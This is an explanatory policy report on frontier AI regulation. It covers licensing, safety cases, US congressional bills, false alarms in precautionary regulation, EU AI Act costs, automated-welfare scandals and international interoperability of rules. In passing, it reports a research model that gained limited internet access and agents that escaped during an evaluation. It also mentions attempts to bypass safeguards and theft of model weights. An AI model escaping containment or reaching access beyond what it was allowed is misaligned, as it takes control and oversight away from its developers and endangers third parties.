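On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had told the US government first, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency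 had already urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

The agency had also asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, though the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

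Goldwasser's argument is good, and the facts of the case strengthen it. If two companies independently found weaknesses, a third could too, perhaps without telling anyone. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would then mainly slow down the companies that had warned the authorities.

But she was arguing about research, and a laboratory can keep looking for weaknesses while it withholds the model that finds them. The companies' tests before release gave governments and banks a chance to change their systems first, which is a reason to hold models back for a while. Her argument also depends on defenders having something to switch to. Here they have the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which the companies say the findings do not affect. Her argument applies poorly to research on pathogens, because people cannot replace their immune systems.

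The episode is poor evidence of how much damage an early release would have done. As long as the companies withhold the details, most outsiders have to take their word for how serious the weaknesses are.

### Power and lost benefits

Licensing frontier models would also affect who can build them. Suppose an application costs $50 million in testing and legal fees. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $100 million. If the government also restricted open-weight models, licensed firms would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Officials would gain power too, because a company that needs their permission has a reason to do them favours.

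Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The market is also already concentrated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and the cost of computing power probably keeps out more competitors than a licence would. Concentration is a stronger objection to lifting a ban for only a few companies, because a company that alone had permission to build superintelligence could become more powerful than any government that licensed it.

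During any delay, society also goes without whatever the model would have achieved in medicine, other sciences and defence. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

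The Future of Life Institute responds that AI tools can help solve pressing problems without anyone building superintelligence. This is plausible for many problems. The argument is weaker when a developer withholds a model because it could provide dangerous information about biology, since a vaccine researcher may need the same information about viruses as an attacker. One compromise is to give vetted users access first, as the Commerce Department did in June when it allowed a few cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 before everyone else.

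### Capability triggers, safety cases and approval

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* has since described signs of a consensus forming around a milder approach, in which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks. Many of these frameworks use capability triggers, as the EU's Code does. A trigger spares harmless models most of the burden, but it fails if testers miss a dangerous ability or the company sets the trigger too high.

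A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer would break the process into steps and test whether the model gives significant help with each one. If the model helps with none of the steps that amateurs find hard, the argument is fairly simple. If it does help, the developer must instead show that its safeguards stop such requests and withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and that nobody can steal the model's weights and remove the safeguards. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on this second kind of argument, which can fail in more ways.

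OpenAI adopted safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

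These pauses show that a leading developer can stop. They were short, though. At METR's rate of growth, 11 days is about a tenth of the time horizon's doubling time. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to resume, so its pauses are a poor guide to what a company would do if the problem took a year to fix and a competitor was close behind. Safety cases have a similar limitation, because even a careful one does little to protect the public unless someone independent can reject it.

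Requiring approval before release gives an outside regulator the power to hold a model back, as already happens with medicines. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes the system for medicines but questions whether general precautionary frameworks suit large language models, and favors rules for specific applications. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug trial measures the effect of a known dose on a known disease, while a frontier model has no fixed list of uses. An AI regulator could still require good evidence about a few grave dangers without certifying that the model is safe for every use.

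The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the agency falls behind, it must either let models through unexamined or delay them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Another approach lets companies release a model but requires them to be able to stop it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This is an easy precaution for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it cannot stop copies running on other people's computers.

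### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
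|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer satisfy? | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards |
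| Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | Probably the government | The developer | Depends on how officials write the standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to strong precaution because a model without approval stays off the market, but Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

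Testing before internal use matters because a requirement that applies only at release would not have covered the July break-in. Testing earlier would not have been enough on its own, because the agents escaped during an evaluation, so the test environment also has to be secure. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, pushed in August to add rules on containing models to the act for this reason.

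The bills also differ over who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backed the original FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. Competition might produce better tests, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, it could also reward lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five laboratories to examine, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The White House is already pressing frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and its SI Force has given them until 31 December to do so.

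The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for its losses, and developers would have to consider more of the harm they cause when deciding what to release. Liability does less to deter catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets.

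Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work, though the trend may well not hold that long. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but developers would have no binding federal test to pass until the standards took effect, just as Anthropic had none in June.

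## What happens when regulators act too early or too late?

Advocates of precaution in AI regulation point to asbestos, while critics point to health scares that came to nothing. These examples are a poor guide to how often regulators act too early or too late, because each side chooses cases that support its view. A few researchers have tried to count such errors more fairly, and data protection law and automated welfare decisions provide evidence more closely related to AI.

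### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* covers fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs. The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain passed dust regulations in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears on average about 40 years after first exposure.

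The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The European Environment Agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in expected building and compensation costs. These figures leave out what substitutes would have cost in 1965, when some were not yet available. Asbestos also prevented deaths from fire, and *The Lancet* wrote in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. The journal grossly underestimated the danger, but its view shows that a ban did not look like an easy choice at the time.

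The long delay before people fell ill made the evidence misleading. By the time doctors could measure the harm from past exposure, factories had usually become less dusty. The industry could therefore always argue that current levels were safe, and nobody could refute this for another 20 to 40 years.

The European Environment Agency chose cases in which early warnings proved right, so its collection leaves out warnings that officials ignored and that turned out to be wrong. The collection is therefore good evidence that delay can cause serious harm, but not that it usually does. The agency acknowledges that the 2013 sequel also consists mostly of missed harms, though PreventionWeb counts five stories in it that show the benefits of a quick response.

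### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the 2001 report, the editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none that were suitable. For the sequel, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* they identified 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They judged only four of these to be real false alarms, meaning that a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

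| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their broad conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their 88 cases come from critics' complaints, not from a sample of all precautionary measures, so the four false alarms among them do not show how often precaution fails. The 32 undecided cases could also change the result a great deal. One of them already looks more like a false alarm, because a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

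Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If Cox is right, the review required much stronger evidence to call something harmless than to call it harmful. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since they included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

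The most harmful of the four genuine false alarms was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

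Yet the decision was defensible on the evidence available. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, while the vaccination budget was $135 million. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%, ignoring side effects. One adviser proposed the more flexible plan of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The programme's leaders thought that distribution would then take too long, and reportedly never discussed the idea openly.

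Food irradiation, another of the four cases, shows how hard it is to measure forgone benefits. In 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, the US government withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon. It gave no new approvals for irradiated food until the 1980s. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. But many shoppers refused to buy irradiated food, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illnesses, so nobody knows how much of that saving Americans lost.

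Comparing governments across many risks avoids relying on famous cases. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compiled a list of 2,878 risks and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. They scored Europe as 1, the United States as −1 and a tie as 0, and gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of. The average score was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after 1990, but the change was equivalent to only three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

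This makes it harder to blame Europe's smaller technology industry on a generally more cautious culture. However, the researchers scored how precautionary the announced rules were, without examining how well governments enforced them, what the rules achieved or how often precaution was a mistake. They also gave every risk equal weight, so a strict rule on a minor hazard could cancel out a lax rule on a major one.

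### What the AI Act costs companies

Nobody has yet measured the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which lawmakers postponed until December 2027. The available figures are forecasts, and most come from one study that the Commission ordered before it proposed the law.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. The European Commission took €170,000 as the cost of an average system, so 17% is about €29,000. A company would pay the full amount only if it did not already meet any of the requirements. The Commission assumed that companies would meet many of them anyway, so it estimated the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

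A much larger figure, which made the headlines, came from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS, the institute that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. That correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion.

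Mueller had a better point about small firms. He put the cost at up to €400,000 for a business that needs a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. CEPS itself estimates that a system takes €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out on the grounds that most companies making AI already have such a system. That is plausible for medical device manufacturers but less so for start-ups.

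If the Lyon company has a turnover of €4 million and no quality management system, CEPS's figures imply that complying would cost it €264,000 to €401,000 in the first year, or 7% to 10% of turnover. Its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is only €120,000. A small firm that cared only about money might therefore prefer to risk the fine, so the authorities' power to take its product off the market matters more. Simpler paperwork can also narrow the gap between the cost of complying and the fine. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected its proposal for lighter documentation for smaller firms to save at least €225 million a year.

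Outside checks look fairly cheap compared with setting up a quality management system. BSI (2025), a certification body, charges €2,390 a day to assess such a system under the Act. Ten days would cost €23,900 before other fees, at most an eighth of the setup cost. Cost is therefore a weak reason for letting most companies assess themselves, and the shortage of qualified assessors is a better one.

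The European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). By then the duties for listed uses such as hiring will have applied for little more than a year.

### Investment, apps and late launches

The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In their first results, the number of EU deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. They had only a few months of data, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

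Rebecca Janßen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. The lost launches may matter more than the exits, because many existing apps have few users and nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. In the economists' model, the law reduced the long-run benefit to users by about a third.

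These are serious losses, but neither study estimates the value of privacy. Some of the missing apps may have made money by collecting data that users would not knowingly have given away, and their disappearance could mean that the law worked.

AI companies have also launched several products late in Europe:

| Product | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | GDPR |
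| Google Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | GDPR |
| Meta AI | Reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after the United States | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in March 2025, five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |

The AI Act caused none of these delays, and the Digital Markets Act protects competition, not safety. Only the Italian regulator ordered a company to stop offering a product. The other companies chose to hold their products back, in two cases after questions from the Irish data protection authority. A company that dislikes a law also has a reason to blame it for a delay.

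David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy ordered the block, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose. OpenAI restored the service after it gave users more information and a way to keep their conversations out of its training data. The short-term loss seems to have been small, partly because the block was easy to evade, but this also meant it protected fewer people.

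### The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt

Some of the clearest harms from checking automated decisions too late come from governments' own systems. From the mid-2000s until 2019, Dutch tax officials wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. Child protection services took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though it is unclear how often the debts were the cause. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

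From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims to examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims could not see the reasons for the score. The authority could have caught the effect of nationality before launch by running the model on old claims and comparing how often it flagged Dutch and foreign parents whose claims were equally accurate.

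But such a test would have prevented only part of the harm. The accusations began years before the model was used, and the demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed people using simple arithmetic. It divided their yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. The system would attribute A$500 of income to every fortnight, and the government would demand money back. She would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old. Strong precaution would have placed the burden of proof on the government.

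The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. The commission's 2023 report found that the scheme had cost the government A$565 million more than it saved. A trial comparing a few hundred of the averages with real payslips would have revealed the problem. Even if the trial had cost A$1 million, a one-in-500 chance of preventing the A$565 million loss would have justified it.

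But government lawyers did find the problem in advance. In 2014 they warned that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, and officials went ahead anyway. Advance assessments do little good if the people who want the system can ignore them. The AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

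Both scandals are poor arguments for delaying chatbots, because people can't switch tax offices as they can chatbots, and both schemes took money from families who had little of it. Most of the European product delays only postponed a convenience. A government could reasonably require strict checks before it automates decisions about benefits while regulating consumer software fairly lightly. To decide how strict those checks should be, it would also need to know how many harmless public systems they would delay, which nobody seems to have counted.

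### Making mistakes cheaper

The formula for weighing false alarms against missed harms takes the cost of each error as given, but governments can also reduce those costs.

Regulatory sandboxes limit how many people a trial affects and how long it lasts. Suppose a company in Lyon tests its CV-screening tool on 500 applicants while recruiters also read every application. If the tool discriminates, it can affect at most 500 people, and a recruiter can correct its mistakes. If it works well, the company gains evidence to show regulators and customers. Under the AI Act, the company agrees a plan with a national authority, which can stop the trial if a serious risk cannot be reduced. The company faces no fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

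Most results from regulatory sandboxes so far concern business success. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that entered it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. This does not show that their customers were safer. Spain selected twelve high-risk AI systems for a trial of the AI Act's rules in 2025 and used the trial to write guides for other companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU-level sandbox for systems that it supervises itself, along with easier testing in real conditions, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*.

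Regulatory sandboxes suit a CV-screening tool much better than a general-purpose model. A regulator can confine the tool to one employer and one kind of decision, but many of a general-purpose model's risks come from uses that nobody has listed. Small trials also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would use a model to attack a hospital, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including one. A model that escapes its test environment can also harm outsiders, however few users the trial has. For these risks, regulators learn more from experts who look for dangerous abilities in a secure laboratory.

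Review and expiry clauses limit how long a mistake lasts. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and dropped them only in 2000, after evidence that the mechanism behind the rat cancers does not operate in humans. An expiry date could have forced Congress to reconsider sooner. Permissions can expire too, which limits how long a missed harm continues. The EU first approves the active ingredient of a pesticide for no more than ten years, after which the manufacturer has to justify the approval again.

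A review is much weaker when the rule has no expiry date, because the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. But an expiry date can end a restriction that is still needed if legislators cannot agree on a new one. For irreversible dangers, it is safer to keep the restriction until a regulator has reviewed the evidence, and to set a firm deadline for the review.

Liability lets a company release a product but makes it pay for any damage the product does, so the maker of a harmless product pays little. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They apply to injuries, damaged property and lost data but not to discrimination on its own, so they would not help an applicant whom the CV tool unfairly rejected. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, also doubt that liability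 stops companies from selling unsafe products. A company may weigh a small, uncertain risk of lawsuits against large profits now, and it can avoid paying in full by settling or declaring bankruptcy.

Voeneky and Schmidt propose that makers of high-risk AI pay a financial guarantee into a fund before selling their products. Independent experts would set the amount after assessing how a product might cause losses, how likely and how large those losses would be, and the company's finances. The company would have to test the product before sale and monitor it afterwards, and the experts would reassess the guarantee regularly, perhaps every year. The fund would pay for any damage the product caused. If it caused none, the company would get its money back after, for example, five to ten years.

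Suppose the experts ask the Lyon company for a €1 million guarantee, and the company borrows the money at 8% interest. If the tool causes no damage in five years, the false alarm has cost the company €400,000 in interest, but it could sell the tool throughout. If the tool does cause damage, the victims can claim up to €1 million even if the company has gone bankrupt. The company also has a reason to collect good evidence, because the experts can lower the guarantee if the risk proves smaller than they feared.

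The method works best when experts can estimate losses from experience, as they increasingly can with self-driving cars. They have no comparable record for loss of control over a frontier model, and a company could not post a guarantee large enough to cover a catastrophe. Voeneky and Schmidt intend guarantees to supplement preventive rules, so a frontier developer would still need to test its model before release, however much it had paid into the fund.

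## How can different countries' AI rules be made to fit together?

A company that sells one AI system in several countries often has to prove the same thing to each government. Some of this work adds no protection, because a second laboratory that repeats a competent test seldom finds anything new. But governments disagree about how much risk to accept, and a single rule would override some of their choices. Many governments therefore aim for interoperability, which keeps their rules different but lets companies use one set of compliance work to satisfy several of them.

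### Six ways to align rules

| Method | What states give up | What firms save | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Freedom to set their own level of protection | Nearly all duplicate work | One mistake applies everywhere |
| Mutual recognition of rules | Control over products made under foreign rules | Meeting a second set of rules | Firms choose the country with the weakest rules |
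| Mutual recognition of tests and certificates | The right to repeat a check | A second test or audit | A careless foreign assessor |
| Shared technical standards | Some influence, which passes to committees | Separate designs and procedures | Standards arrive late or favour the firms that write them |
| Mapping one framework onto another | Nothing | Time spent finding overlaps | Firms mistake an overlap for compliance |
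| Imitation of a large market | Nothing formally, but imitators had no say in the rules | Separate versions of a product | The rules do not suit the country that copies them |

The AI Act is an example of identical rules, since it applies directly in all 27 EU member states. When lawmakers postponed its duties for high-risk systems in 2026, the delay applied in every member state, including any whose authorities were ready.

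Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests, certificates or rules as sufficient. Accepting another country's rules is the most far-reaching form. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, for containing less alcohol than German law required. Since then, companies have generally been able to sell throughout the EU what they lawfully sell in one member state, unless the importing country has a good reason to object, such as public health. Australia and New Zealand made a similar arrangement in 1998 but left out medicines and medical devices. Governments seem least willing to trust foreign rules for products that could kill people if something goes wrong, so they are unlikely to use this method for the riskiest AI.

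It also carries the greatest risk that the weakest rule will apply everywhere. In the earlier example with weak tests, a regulator that treated a missed harm as 100 times as bad as a false alarm stopped 98% of harmful systems, while one that treated it as only 10 times as bad stopped 44%. If two countries with these policies accept each other's approvals, developers will apply to the more lenient one, and both countries will stop only 44% of harmful systems.

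Governments keep more control over their rules when they recognise only each other's tests and certificates, because foreign assessors then check products against the importing country's requirements. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998, but the part on medical devices never came into operation, and they did not fully rely on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines until 2019. Article 39 of the AI Act allows similar agreements, under which foreign assessors could carry out the Act's third-party checks. That would help the maker of a face-recognition system more than the Lyon company, which can assess its CV tool itself.

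When countries recognise one another's certificates, protection can weaken even if every regulator is equally strict. Suppose three regulators accept one another's approvals, and each independently stops 90% of harmful systems. If companies apply to all three, 27% of harmful systems get through instead of 10%, because one mistaken approval is enough. In practice, the regulators' mistakes would overlap, so the figure would be lower. Regulators can remove this increase by recognising rejections as well as approvals.

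### Who writes the standards?

Shared standards can make test results comparable even where governments have no agreement. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. A joint committee of two international bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote it, and national standards organisations voted on it. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows the standard. The certificate may reassure customers, but it doesn't oblige EU authorities to presume that the company complies with the AI Act.

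A European harmonised standard does create that presumption. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee of experts. The Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first of these standards, on quality management, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

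The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that too. In late October 2026, the quality management standard was still the only harmonised one. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee has 18 publications, including background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and 35 more in development. The risk management standard is among those still in development.

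Part of the delay arises because many experts and national bodies must reach consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut that lets the committee skip the final vote if the public consultation on a draft has a positive result. The committee then addresses any comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may rely on a flawed text while they wait for the correction.

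Europe could not save time by simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still make a biased product. The AI Act requires evidence about each high-risk product and the people it affects.

Duties based on rights are also hard to turn into technical requirements. Equal treatment can be measured in several reasonable ways that can conflict, whereas engineers can agree on the temperature at which a kettle must switch itself off. Suppose a hospital's software flags patients who urgently need a doctor. There are 200 urgent cases among 1,000 older patients and 100 among 1,000 younger ones. In both groups, the software catches 90% of the urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The error rates are equal, but 69% of the flagged older patients are urgent cases, compared with 50% of the flagged younger ones. The developer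 could make the flags equally reliable only by accepting different error rates for the two groups.

Engineers can measure both gaps, but which one matters is a legal and political choice. Standards writers can avoid that choice by specifying a procedure, such as measuring the gaps and recording the reasons for accepting them. But two companies could then follow the same standard and treat patients quite differently. If the standards writers choose a measure instead, they make a decision about equality that people usually expect legislators or judges to make.

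It therefore matters who sits on the committee and whether outsiders can follow its work. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, followed an exchange with the Commission about the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee. According to the AI Standards Hub, until the first public drafts appeared, anyone who wanted a clear picture of the committee's work needed "insider access to committee meetings" or had to piece it together from minutes and draft work programmes.

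### Mapping one framework onto another

Officials can also publish a crosswalk, which maps the matching parts of two frameworks. Many crosswalks start from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, Japan's guidelines for business, a South Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI and several ISO standards.

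For example, item "Govern 1.3" of the American framework calls for procedures to decide how much risk management is needed, given the organisation's tolerance for risk. The mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied and NIST published, matches this item to the clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment in the final draft of the ISO standard. A company that has documented its risk assessment for an ISO auditor can therefore reuse much of that work for an American customer who asks about Govern 1.3.

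The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* similarly describes the 2023 mapping with Singapore as a guide to meeting one framework's criteria by adopting the other. A second mapping with Singapore, NIST (2025), covers generative AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared the two frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001 and found significant common ground, though some guidance is more specific than others.

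Two sets of rules can have matching clauses that mean different things. In the American framework, "risk" includes benefits as well as harms, while in the AI Act it covers only harms. Japanese and American officials were right to compare their terminology before comparing concepts in NIST's *Crosswalk 2*.

A mapping also has no legal force. NIST warns that listing a mapping does not mean that NIST endorses it or that it is complete. Mappings also go out of date. NIST's list still includes a January 2023 comparison with the proposed AI Act, which lawmakers later rewrote and have since amended. A mapping is an easy way for a company to find work it can reuse, but the company still has to check the current law.

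### The Brussels effect

Countries' rules can become more alike without any agreement between governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. Companies that want European customers may build all their products to EU rules because making separate versions costs more. They may then support similar laws at home so that local competitors have to pay for compliance too.

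The AI Act's influence outside Europe depends on how hard it is for companies to make a separate European version of their products. A company can easily show a notice only to European users, or launch a feature in Europe months late, as Meta and Apple did. But a developer that removes biased or dangerous material from its training data usually ends up with one model for everyone. The Act is therefore more likely to change how companies train models worldwide than what they tell users outside Europe.

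Other countries' AI rules resemble the EU's AI Act to varying degrees. Chile's bill and South Korea's law have a similar structure, but South Korea's threshold for large models matches the figure in a 2023 American executive order, not the EU's. Japan and the United Kingdom chose different approaches altogether.

Similar laws can also have a common source. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* traces how ethical principles from engineers and researchers spread into national law without any treaty. British robotics principles from 2010 and the Asilomar AI principles from 2017 came before the EU's 2021 proposal, which absorbed many such ideas. A law's resemblance to the AI Act is therefore weak evidence that a country copied the Act.

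Countries that do copy the Act also need standards, assessors and authorities, which the EU itself did not have ready on time.

### One hospital system in three markets

Suppose a company in Busan makes software that ranks emergency patients by how soon they need a doctor. It wants to sell the software in South Korea, the EU and the United States.

In the EU, the software is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessor. If so, the AI Act applies on top of device law from August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A triage tool that is not a medical device falls under Annex III of the Act and faces the high-risk duties from December 2027, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide*. If both routes cover the software, the company follows the device procedure,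 as the EU clarified in the Digital Omnibus.

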